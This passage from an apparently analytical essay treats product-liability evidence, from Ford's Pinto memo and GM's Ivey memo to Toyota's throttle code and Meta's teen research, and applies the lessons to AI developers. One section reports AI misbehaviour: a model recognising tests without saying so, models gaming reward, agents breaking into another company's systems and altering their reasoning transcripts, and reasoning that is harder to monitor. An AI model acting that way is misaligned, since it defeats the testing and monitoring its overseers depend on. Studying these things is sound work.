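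Tesla later replaced much of this code. Its release notes for version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024, described a single network trained on millions of video clips, in place of more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. A network like that can learn to roll through stop signs without anyone writing 5.6 into the code, and it probably will if the drivers in the clips rarely stop completely. The victim's lawyer would then ask how Tesla chose the clips. If engineers decided whether to filter out rolling stops, that decision may be as easy to read as a speed limit written in code.

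Removing a learned habit also takes different work from removing a written rule. In 2022 Tesla could turn off one function and say so. To remove a learned habit, engineers have to retrain the network and then test whether the habit is gone. A developer that replaces written rules with training therefore depends more on test reports, and its internal records will contain more of them and fewer written rules.

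Regulators can also act on behaviour alone, without first finding a written rule. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because its software might cause crashes (Fortune, 2023). The regulator's examples included cars that went straight on from turn-only lanes and cars that did not stop completely at stop signs, a year after Tesla had promised to disable the rolling stop. In October 2025 the regulator began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road.

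### Crash choices in driverless cars

Philosophers and carmakers have argued for years about whether to program a driverless car for a crash it can't avoid, such as one where it can spare two pedestrians only by hitting a third or killing its passenger. The philosopher Patrick Lin has argued that a human driver's swerve is a reflex, whereas a programmed swerve is decided in advance and looks more like premeditation. This difference matters for liability because a jury may be more willing to forgive a driver who had half a second to react than an engineer who had months to decide.

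In 2016 Car and Driver quoted a Mercedes-Benz safety manager, Christoph von Hugo, as saying that the company's future cars would save the people inside. After a public outcry, the parent company, Daimler, replied that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. A carmaker would not want such a rule in its files, because whether it favors passengers or pedestrians, a lawyer for an injured person from the other group will read it to the jury.

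A trained car will also act in that half second, and a pedestrian's expert could test how it behaves in simulation. Fatal dilemmas are rare. A more typical choice is how much room to leave a cyclist when there is a truck in the next lane. All driverless cars routinely make this choice, whether an engineer set the distance or the network learned it.

Since 2021, Germany's road traffic law has required a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to put human life above property and forbidden it to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age. A carmaker could probably prove compliance more easily with a written rule than with a trained network, so having the rule on file could be an advantage in Germany.

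### What readable objectives do for people who sue

The public benefit of inspectable objectives is clearest in discrimination law. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that using algorithms to choose among applicants for jobs, loans or college places can make discrimination easier to prove. A hiring manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or not know it, but if an algorithm rejects her, investigators have more to examine.

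"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" separates two algorithms that people often confuse. The "screener" scores each applicant. The "trainer" produces the screener from past data, and people decide what outcome the screener should predict, what information it may use and which past cases it learns from. A police department could train a screener to predict which recruits will make the most arrests or which will get on best with the community, and that choice would change whom it hires. A rejected applicant's lawyer can ask why the department chose to predict arrests. The lawyer can also change one fact in the application and rerun the screener to see whether the score changes, a test nobody can run on a human manager's decision.

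Kleinberg and colleagues draw their proof from the screener's stated objective, its stored training data and experiments on its outputs. They do not think anyone needs to read its code, or that doing so would reveal much. Outsiders could even detect some kinds of sabotage. If a firm deliberately built a poor screener that hurt one group, an auditor could train another from the same materials and check whether the new one was clearly more accurate.

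All this depends on firms keeping the materials, and the paper proposes that the law require them to, partly so that the materials are available in discovery. It warns that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. A firm that voluntarily keeps everything gives rejected applicants the means to prove their case, while a competitor that keeps nothing may escape liability. The records can also clear a firm if they show that a gap between groups comes from differences that already existed among the applicants. Keeping them is therefore a legal risk mainly for firms that have discriminated, or that fear a jury will misunderstand an innocent gap.

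The argument is harder to apply to a modern chat assistant. A job screener has one stated outcome, but developers often train an assistant with a reward that comes from another trained model, which predicts what human raters prefer. That part of the objective is no easier to read than the assistant. Few plaintiffs could afford to retrain a large model to see what a different choice would have done. An assistant also has no single field for an expert to change. The expert can vary a conversation and compare the answers, but the two sides will argue about which variations are fair.

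### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers are developing tools that make trained systems easier to interpret. As a language model works, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry information from one step of the computation to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the complicated outputs of earlier tools for studying activations "don't speak for themselves". The method it introduces produces ordinary sentences, which a juror could read.

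*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The reward is higher the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Anthropic used the method to check its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model seemed to have recognised a test without mentioning it.

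A finding like that could undermine a developer's other evidence. Suppose the maker of the medicines assistant wants to show the jury 10,000 safety tests in which the assistant behaved well. If the company's own readings suggest that the assistant recognised 3,000 of them as tests, the family's lawyer will argue that the company knew its results might not predict how the assistant treats real users. The readings would therefore weaken the company's defence, even though they gave it a better idea of whether its product was safe.

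The company could argue that the readings are unreliable. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret, so a description might score well and still mislead a human reader. Federal judges can exclude expert evidence if the method is unsound. They consider whether anyone has tested it, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. The company could also quote the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Technical primer* (December 2026) described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as "poorly understood".

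That argument is harder for a company to make if it relies on the readings itself. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, although these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their case studies by independent methods. To prove notice, the family would not have to establish that a reading was correct. It could argue that a reasonable company would have investigated such a warning, even if it might have been a false alarm.

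*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells tools for reading models, reports that an internal signal appears when a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task, and that detectors can pick it up in real time. What a model "knows" is not notice to the company that made it, though the paper's title would appeal to a plaintiff's lawyer. As with the self-harm flags in the Raine case, the plaintiff would still have to show that an alarm reached someone at the company.

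Investigators can read a model's written reasoning without translating it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, some of which the agents had altered. Such transcripts may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If they do become less informative, lawyers will need the activations more. Even if the developer never reads the activations, an expert with the weights and the exact conversation can largely recompute them later.

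Some developers also publish what they want their models to do. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, both written in plain English with a public change history. The Raine family's amended complaint already relies on alleged changes to OpenAI's instructions about self-harm. If a model departs from its specification, a plaintiff might argue that it has a manufacturing defect, like a car that left the factory missing a bolt. Manufacturers are strictly liable when a product differs from its intended design. The developer would answer that every copy of the model behaves the same way, so any fault is in the design. It is not clear which argument courts will accept. A specification also records only what the developer asked for, which may differ from what the model learned.

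### Whether opacity protects a developer

A developer that builds a system nobody can read still has to explain why it chose the training data and the reward, and why it stopped testing and released the product when it did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the potential for discrimination lies in human choices like these, not in what happens inside the "black box". A court could treat these choices as design choices, like where to put a fuel tank.

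Outsiders can also test the product, as the publishers suing OpenAI did. Under the consumer-expectations test, a plaintiff may be able to prove a defect from the product's behaviour alone. Readable code can help a plaintiff, as Toyota's source code did in a 2013 trial over unintended acceleration, but injured people won product cases long before products had code. Some rules even let a court presume a defect if a product is too complex for the claimant to prove one.

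An opaque design still has some value to a defendant. It gives the most protection against punitive damages, because outside tests can't replace proof of what managers knew. It also makes a case more expensive, because the plaintiff has to pay an expert to reconstruct what a formula would have shown on one page. A family with a claim worth $50,000 may not find a lawyer willing to take it. But opacity also makes it harder for the developer to show that it took care. The maker of the first video app could point to its penalty for distress, while the maker of the second would need an expert to show that its network gave distress any weight.

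None of these cases shows a developer choosing an opaque design for legal reasons. X says that dropping hand-made features simplified its data pipelines and serving systems. Trained networks also drive cars and rank posts better than most hand-written rules do, which is reason enough to build them. A legal motive would be hard for outsiders to detect, since it would probably appear in confidential advice from a lawyer.

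Legal risk seems more likely to influence smaller decisions than the choice of which network to use. A company would lose a great deal by choosing a worse-performing network just to change what a future plaintiff might find. But it can easily leave the reason for a changed weight out of the change log, or delete a monitor's readings after 30 days.

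## Safety analyses used against Ford, General Motors and Toyota

Lawyers who advise engineers to leave such reasons out often have the Ford Pinto in mind. Ford did make a cost calculation, and a jury did award $125 million in punitive damages, but the jury never read the calculation. In the familiar version of the story, the jury read it and learned that Ford had found letting people burn to death cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer fuel tank.

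### The Pinto memo and the Pinto trial

Two Ford analysts, Grush and Saunby, wrote the memo in 1973 for NHTSA, which was considering a limit on how much fuel a car could leak when it rolled over. They put the cost of compliance at $11 for each of the 12.5 million cars and light trucks that all manufacturers together sold in the US in a year, or $137.5 million. Against this they set 180 burn deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700:

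$36 million + $12.06 million + $1.47 million = $49.53 million

On these figures the rule was not worth its cost, but valuing a life at more than about $690,000 would have reversed the result. Ford's figure of $200,000 per life was close to NHTSA's own estimate of what a road death cost society, although Viscusi writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that Ford took it from typical court awards.

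This analysis could not have influenced the design of the Pinto in the best-known lawsuit. Ford built Lilly Gray's Pinto in October 1971, and it burned in May 1972, more than a year before Grush and Saunby finished their memo. The car had stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind, so a study of rollovers would have been little help to its designers. Gray died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The memo became famous through Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which presented it as Ford's reason for not changing the fuel tank. A teaching case from AGSM, an Australian business school, also attributes Ford's decision not to modify the Pinto to this analysis.

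Viscusi also writes that the plaintiffs used the memo in court, but according to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the trial judge excluded it. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had been in charge of crash testing, did tell the jurors that the company weighed deaths and injuries against savings, and Grimshaw's lawyer assured them there was plenty of documentation for this.

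The documents the jurors did see were much more relevant to the crash. Ford had filmed a prototype hitting a fixed barrier at 21.5 miles per hour. The filler neck tore away, and bolt heads on the axle housing punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the driver's compartment. Pintos that engineers had reinforced, or fitted with a rubber bladder inside the tank, passed at about the same speeds. The plaintiffs also had the prices of possible design changes. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would together have cost $15.30 a car and protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The car that hit Gray's Pinto was travelling at 28 to 37 miles per hour.

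The most damaging paper was probably exhibit 125, a report that Ford engineers presented to a meeting of senior managers in April 1971. They recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protective linings that cost $4 to $8 a car. (A footnote in the appeal opinion gives $10.9 million, but in 1984 a Georgia court quoted $20.9 million from what appears to be the same report.) The engineers had a technical reason to wait, since further tests might have shown that a stronger structure was enough. But they put no value on a life and counted only what Ford would spend or save, so a proper cost-benefit analysis might have looked better.

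Grimshaw's lawyer asked for $100 million in punitive damages, and the jury awarded $125 million. The trial judge thought 44 times the compensation was too much and cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, which the appeal court upheld. With about $2.5 million in compensation for Grimshaw and $560,000 for Gray's family, Ford owed roughly $6.6 million before interest and legal fees. The punitive part was about 0.05% of the company's net worth. (The appeal judges misplaced the decimal point and wrote 0.005%.)

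The verdict against Ford is easier to explain as punishment for selling the car without repairs than for doing a safety analysis. The appeal judges did condemn Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", which sounds like punishment for the analysis, but to support conscious disregard they relied on evidence that executives knew the crash results, knew of cheap repairs and sold the car without them. The trial judge had also told the jury that the law did not require Ford to build the safest possible car.

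The crash tests proved that the tank was vulnerable and that managers knew it, but not that Pintos were unusually deadly on the road. Ford offered accident statistics from Washington State to show that they were not, but the judge excluded the data, partly because the sample was small and included later, modified Pintos. Mother Jones had estimated at least 500 burn deaths. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, reviewed the record in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) and put the number of deaths in rear-end fires at 27. WardsAuto cites his figure in a correction to its own earlier account of exploding Pintos. Schwartz thought the car's overall safety record was about average for its class, though it did somewhat worse in the kind of fire that killed Gray.

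Ford also faced a criminal trial in Indiana after three young women died in a Pinto in 1978. The law professor Richard Epstein writes that Ford got the case moved to another town because of local prejudice, and the jury there acquitted the company. The judge had kept most of Ford's internal papers from the jurors, which may have helped Ford, but prosecutors also had to meet a higher standard of proof than Grimshaw did.

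### General Motors and the Ivey memo

In June 1973 Edward Ivey, a young engineer in the Oldsmobile division of General Motors (GM), wrote a page and a half on what burn deaths cost the company. He assumed at most 500 such deaths a year in GM cars, $200,000 for each death and 41 million GM cars on the road, according to Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo*:

500 × $200,000 / 41,000,000 ≈ $2.40 per car

A second calculation, for newly built cars only, came to $2.20. Ivey made no recommendation and added that a death was "really beyond value, subjectively".

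The memo mattered most in a lawsuit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said that moving its tank further from the bumper would have cost $8.59, which Viscusi notes was about four times the benefit Ivey had calculated. The comparison is rough because Ivey's $2.40 covers one year of deaths, while moving the tank would reduce the risk for the life of the car. GM was building about 5 million cars a year, so 41 million cars represented about eight years of production, and eight years of deaths would come to about $20 a car. But moving the tank would not have prevented every fire. Viscusi mainly objects to the value Ivey placed on a life. At $7 million, which was typical of economists' estimates by the time of the Malibu trial, the $2.20 becomes $77 and the change is clearly worthwhile.

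In court, Ivey's reason for doing the calculation became more important than its quality. If he had written it on his own and shown it to nobody, GM could argue that it was irrelevant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer’s Memo Returns to Haunt GM*, he told the company's lawyers in a 1981 interview that he had done the work for Oldsmobile's management, to see how much the division could spend on fuel systems, and he named engineers who he believed had received copies. One of the lawyers, Don Howard, wrote that Ivey's documents were among the "potentially most harmful and most damaging" the company had. Notes from a second interview in 1983 record that Ivey "did not do it on his own" and name two people who might have assigned it, as Mother Jones' *Side-Saddle Madness* (1998) reported.

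In 1983, GM sent the memo in a box of documents to Darrel Peters, a lawyer for a burned driver. A protective order barred Peters from sharing it, but at a conference he told other plaintiffs' lawyers how to ask for it, and a judge made him pay about $8,500 for doing so. When one of those lawyers questioned Ivey under oath in 1984, Ivey said he could not remember why he had written the memo or whether anyone had read it. He gave much the same answer at least 20 times over the following years. GM used his testimony to persuade judges to exclude the memo as one engineer's intellectual exercise. Its lawyers did not disclose the interview notes and later claimed attorney-client privilege for them.

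This worked for about 15 years, until a Florida case over the death of a 13-year-old boy, Shane McGee. GM first denied having any documents about the memo, but the family's lawyers pointed out that it had admitted having them in an earlier case. The judge ordered GM to produce the papers, threatened it with severe sanctions when it refused, and let the jury see both the memo and the notes. The jurors awarded $33 million in 1998. A Georgia judge, Gino Brogdon, later found that GM had obstructed justice by concealing what Ivey had first told its lawyers, although he found no proof that they had induced him to forget. GM maintains that it never misled a court. One of its lawyers said Ivey had only speculated in the interviews and was more careful under oath.

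The next trial arose from a crash on Christmas Eve 1993, when a speeding drunk driver hit Patricia Anderson's Malibu from behind and its fuel tank exploded. The fire burned Anderson, her four children and a friend. In July 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them about $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Their lawyers had used Ivey's memo to show that GM was callous and the interview notes to show that it was deceitful.

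The judge cut the punitive award to $1.09 billion six weeks later. The victims offered to accept $300 million if GM recalled similar cars, but the company refused and appealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Files Appeal of $1.2-Billion Verdict, Calling Trial Unfair*. GM complained that the judge had not let it tell jurors about the car's safety record or that the other driver was drunk. Just Auto reported that GM then settled for an undisclosed amount.

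This jury's reasons for punishing GM are harder to identify. One juror told reporters that people were "just like numbers" to GM, which sounds like an objection to the analysis itself. Another complained that GM could have built a safer car. *$4.9 Billion Awarded In Exploding Gas Tank Case* (The Seattle Times, 1999) reports that the jurors also found that GM had acted with fraud or malice. They had just read what GM's lawyers had kept from other courts. Viscusi argued that the award arose partly because GM had done the analysis. That seems right, but the years of concealment probably contributed a good deal too. One plaintiffs' lawyer thought the memo would have "melted into history" if GM had not fought so hard to suppress it.

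Concealing the memo may still have saved GM money. James Butler, who represented plaintiffs against the company, estimated the savings at hundreds of millions of dollars in smaller settlements and verdicts. He had no way to check that figure, but until 1998 plaintiffs had to settle or go to trial without the memo.

### Reading Toyota's throttle software

In 2007, Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry in Oklahoma when it sped up and would not stop. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. By the time the case came to trial in October 2013, Toyota had paid about $1.6 billion to settle claims that defects had reduced the value of its cars, but it had won both injury cases that had reached a verdict, according to Claims Journal (2013). Toyota won a third injury case in California that month.

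The main evidence in Bookout's case was the code that controlled the throttle. Toyota's programmers wrote it to run a car, so it contained no estimate of deaths or costs. The plaintiffs' expert Michael Barr led a team of seven engineers who began reading the code in January 2012, in a secure room near his home in Maryland. He then wrote a report of more than 800 pages, by his own account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). Toyota protected its trade secrets much as OpenAI later protected its training data, but the experts still got the evidence they needed.

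The engine computer ran several small programs, called tasks, at once. Barr found that a single flipped bit in memory, a 0 that turned into a 1 or the reverse, could stop one of them. One task both controlled the throttle and monitored the accelerator pedal, so if it stopped, the throttle could stay open and pressing or releasing the pedal would have no effect. Barr's trial slides, published by the Center for Auto Safety (2013), list six kinds of programming error in the 2005 Camry that could corrupt memory like this. The experts then deliberately stopped the task in a real car. The car accelerated from 68 miles per hour to more than 90 and kept going for 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the car would recover only after the driver fully released the brake, which a frightened driver is very unlikely to do.

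None of this proved that the task had failed in Bookout's car, and such a failure leaves no trace once the engine is off. NASA engineers had also studied Toyota's electronics for the road-safety regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause of the sudden acceleration. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. But her car had left a 150-foot skid mark, which made it believable that the failure shown to be possible in the code had actually happened. Bookout survived and testified that she had been braking. According to Beasley Allen, the law firm that represented her, Toyota's own tests showed that a properly working car would have stopped before the crash.

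On October 24 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard", according to *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death*. That finding allowed punitive damages, but Toyota settled for a confidential sum before the jurors could set them. A dozen jurors stayed to talk to the judge and the plaintiffs' lawyers. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a product safety research firm, reported that one of Bookout's lawyers came away convinced that the jurors had been ready to punish Toyota for its conduct and a cover-up. That lawyer is not a neutral witness, and the jurors never named a figure.

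The jury had no memo weighing deaths against costs, so it could not have been punishing Toyota for one. It also did not need a document in which an engineer predicted this failure, since poor engineering seems to have been enough for it to find Toyota reckless. Heath Raftery, an engineer who went through the testimony, wrote in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013) that Barr had made a convincing case that the code was bad and that Toyota's procedures for reviewing it and tracking faults were "sorely lacking". More thorough records of code reviews might have helped Toyota.

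Bookout's case is the closest precedent for a lawsuit in which experts inspect an AI model, though an imperfect one. Barr could point to a line of code, name the programming error and compare it with industry standards. An expert cannot do that with a network's weights, and there is no accepted standard for what they should look like. But an AI plaintiff may have better evidence of the failure itself, because a chat service normally stores the conversation. Bookout had to rely on a skid mark because the car's computer had kept no record of its failure.

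### Would the verdicts have been different without an analysis?

Jurors may object to a company putting a price on life, or to its doing nothing when it knew of a danger and a cheap repair. These objections are difficult to separate in a courtroom. Juries mostly see analyses that came before a decision not to act, because an analysis that persuades a company to make the repair usually prevents the injuries that would have led to a trial.

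It helps to consider what a jury would have had if nobody had written the analysis. The Grimshaw jurors would have had exactly the same documents, because the judge kept the memo out. GM faced a similar verdict in Georgia in 1993, when a jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages over the death of 17-year-old Shannon Moseley in a burning pickup. Viscusi connects that award with Ivey's memo, but by the Los Angeles Times's account, no plaintiff could use the memo at trial until 1998. What the jurors kept telling an interviewer was that "they knew". (An appeal court overturned the verdict, and the case settled.)

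A company's analysis of a safety trade-off can also be used to prove that it knew about the danger. In a 1996 Alabama case over door latches on the Chevrolet Blazer, the plaintiff's experts said GM had estimated that repairs would cost $916 million. The jury awarded $100 million in punitive damages to a man paralysed in a crash. GM also had crash tests showing the danger, so the estimate was not the only evidence that it knew, but it was good evidence that somebody had considered the repair and rejected it.

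Appeal judges seem more willing than jurors to judge a company by its decision rather than by the analysis behind it. In Texas, an expert told a jury that Ford weighed the cost of repairing defects against the expected cost of deaths and lawsuits. The jury awarded punitive damages over a seat-belt part. An appeal court threw them out because NHTSA had found parts of that kind acceptable, and the way Ford reached its decision did not make it reckless to use one.

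Putting a dollar value on lives seems to make jurors angrier, as the remarks after the Malibu trial suggest. In Viscusi's experiments, a staff engineer's analysis tripled the median award even when the company said it had never used the analysis. GM had defended the Ivey memo in a similar way. Viscusi links such cases to GM's later neglect of safety analysis, but concedes that nobody has established the link.

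Suppose the maker of the medicines assistant has both the tester's report and a spreadsheet comparing the cost of a delay with the expected number of deaths. Deleting the spreadsheet before anyone threatened to sue might spare the company some of the jury's anger, but the six transcripts would still show that the company knew of the fault. The transcripts are more like Ford's crash film than the Pinto memo. Ford could have avoided making that film only by not crashing the car, and then its engineers would not have learned that the tank needed protecting.

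## Meta's research on its own users as evidence

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for years paid social scientists to study its users, which is the closest it can come to crash-testing its products. In March 2026 it lost two jury trials in one week, with its own research among the evidence. In August it agreed to pay the American states up to $17.1 billion.

### What the researchers found

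In 2019 Instagram's researchers asked teenagers how the app affected them when they were already struggling with something, such as loneliness or their looks. One slide summed up a result as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta later objected that the slide misdescribed the data, because the figure covered only girls who had said they had body-image problems. If 300 of 1,000 girls have such problems and a third of them say Instagram makes things worse, that is 100 girls, or one in ten. Meta also said that on the other 11 issues in the survey, struggling girls more often thought Instagram helped than hurt, and that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers.

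These are fair objections to the headline, but they help Meta less in court, where the slide is evidence of what Instagram's staff believed in 2019. Girls who already dislike their bodies are also those who would most need a warning.

In 2021 Meta surveyed more than 200,000 Instagram users about the previous seven days. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance, and more than a quarter of all users said they had seen bullying. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, emailed the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about such findings that October, which is strong evidence that the company had notice of them. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Béjar testified at a federal trial in August 2026.

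Meta was publishing a much more reassuring number at the time. It estimated that bullying and harassment made up about 0.05% of what people viewed on Instagram. Both figures could be right. If someone sees 1,000 posts a week and each has a 0.05% chance of being bullying, the probability of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

The published figure also counted only posts that broke Meta's rules, while users in the survey decided for themselves what bullying was. But a parent would draw very different conclusions from 0.05% and from "more than a quarter", which is why internal research helps a state that accuses a company of misleading the public. The state can put the published number next to the unpublished one and ask why the company chose the first, without having to prove that the app made anyone ill.

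To test whether an app causes unhappiness, researchers can randomly assign some users to stop using it and compare them with those who continue. This gives better evidence than a survey, which can't rule out that unhappy people simply use the app more. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study of this kind, code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others), according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta obtained the documents in discovery and allege that the company shut the research down after it found causal evidence of harm.

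Meta has said that it stopped because the method was flawed. A likely flaw is that participants knew they had left Facebook, and people who think Facebook is bad for them will expect to feel better without it, an effect researchers can't control for with a placebo. Still, a flawed pilot is normally a reason to run a better study, and the districts' lawyers will want to know why Meta didn't.

The result was also less of a secret than the word "buried" suggests. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American users to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, and in 2020 they reported that leaving made people slightly happier. Of the two studies, though, only the Nielsen study helps prove that Meta had notice.

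### After the Haugen leak

Frances Haugen, the former employee whose documents revealed Facebook's reaction weights, also took the Instagram slides. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on them in September 2021. That month, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop researching mental health harms to its users, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026).

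Zuckerberg's question is the clearest evidence so far that the head of a large technology company considered giving up research because of the trouble it caused. But the trouble at that point came from a leak. An employee can give a reporter a slide whether or not anybody has sued, and a court's ruling that the slide is privileged can't undo the disclosure. Changing the rules of discovery would therefore remove only part of the reason to avoid such research.

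Meta's researchers were still studying teenagers in 2022 and 2023, but apparently under closer supervision. In 2025, current and former employees who had worked on its virtual-reality products told Congress that lawyers began screening research on sensitive subjects, including children, soon after the leak. They said the company suggested that researchers either involve a lawyer, so that privilege might cover the work, or describe their findings more vaguely. Meta disputed this account and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022, though that total does not show which questions the lawyers turned down.

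### Four documents in the District of Columbia

The best evidence that lawsuits influenced the research comes from a privilege dispute. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, and Meta began handing over documents in January 2024. In 2025 the District's lawyers found four documents that seemed to contain legal advice and told Meta, which took them back as privileged. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that privilege did not protect them.

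Williams read all four in private and described them in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025. They are messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. In the first two, the researchers pass on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of a study that showed the company knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development. The stated reason was that government investigators could use those parts. The third is about the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth recounts legal advice on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which the researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives. Williams quoted verbs from the lawyers' advice, including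 "remove," "block" and "limit."

The fourth document is perhaps the most worrying for safety, because if lawyers weaken a report that is going to executives, the people who could change the product may not learn what is wrong with it. Weakening a report that is going to a court, by contrast, makes a lawsuit harder to win.

The District lost two of its three arguments. It argued that Meta had not described the documents well enough in its list of privileged material, but Williams had read them herself and was willing to assume that they were privileged. It also argued that Meta gave up the privilege in October 2021, when its head of global affairs denied that the company hid research it had commissioned. Williams answered that a public denial does not reveal what a lawyer advised.

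The District won on the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses privilege if it used legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. Meta had been facing related federal litigation over its effects on teenagers since at least October 2022, a month before the first of the messages. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in that litigation, and she gave it a week to hand over the documents. She added in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had committed a crime, a fraud or any other misconduct.

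Her reasoning could apply to much ordinary legal work. Companies consult lawyers largely to limit their liability, and no general rule requires a defendant to conduct a study that would help the other side. Removing a finding from an existing study is more serious, because a party to a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence. Much therefore depends on whether Meta kept the earlier drafts, which Williams did not say. If it did, the lawyers may only have changed what the final version emphasised.

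Federal judges have been less receptive. They refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to Meta's research in January 2026 and again in June, and in July an appeals court declined to intervene. Appeals courts seldom take up a privilege dispute before a case ends, so that refusal is weak evidence of which view of the research is right.

Courts could reach different answers on the same facts because they apply different legal tests. The federal cases against the social media companies are consolidated in Oakland, California, where a party in a civil case that wants to see privileged documents must show that the crime or fraud is more likely than not. Williams required only probable cause, and she accepted misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system" in place of an actual crime or fraud.

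A lawyer's advice to drop a study might therefore stay secret in one court and become an exhibit in another. The advice could hurt the company more than the study would have, much as General Motors' interview notes made the Ivey memo more damaging. A jury may forgive a company for not knowing how its app affects teenagers, but it will find that harder if it has read that a lawyer told the researchers not to study the question.

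### The verdicts and the settlement

New Mexico's case reached a jury first. Jurors saw a large amount of Meta's internal correspondence and reports on child safety and heard from executives, engineers and whistleblowers, according to CBS News. In March 2026 they found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. New Mexico allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation, so $375 million equals the maximum penalty for 75,000 violations. Internal records can be expensive for a company under such a law, because the state needs evidence of what the company knew to prove willfulness, and the penalty is then multiplied by the number of violations.

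On August 6 a judge found that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to adopt safety measures for young users and pay another $567 million (The Star, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*, 2026), bringing the total to $942 million.

New Mexico also relied on evidence from outside Meta's files. A university research group supplied some of it, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). State investigators had set up accounts in which they posed as children to see who would contact them.

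The Los Angeles trial concerned one user, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. On March 25, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible, according to MSNBC's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark lawsuit*. Meta's share of the compensation was therefore $2.1 million. The jurors then added $3 million in punitive damages, for a total of $6 million. Those punitive damages equaled the compensation, a modest ratio compared with Grimshaw, where the jury wanted Ford to pay 44 times the compensation. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and 3,000 awards of this size would total $18 billion.

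Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, said they would appeal. A Meta spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026). Haugen told the same outlet that Meta had weighed different ways of building its product and repeatedly chosen profit over safety. She objects to what the company did with its research, and plainly doesn't think it should have done less of it.

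Jurors in Nashville heard opening statements in Tennessee's case against Meta on July 27, according to CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026). The case centred on internal Meta documents. A Meta safety executive told jurors she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but believed there was no evidence so far of anything beyond "problematic use", as Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports. A scientist might say the same about an open question, but a plaintiff's lawyer would ask what the company had done to answer it. Four weeks into the trial, Tennessee joined the national settlement, and the trial ended without a verdict. The state's share is $751.9 million, according to Baker Donelson's *17 Billion and Counting*.

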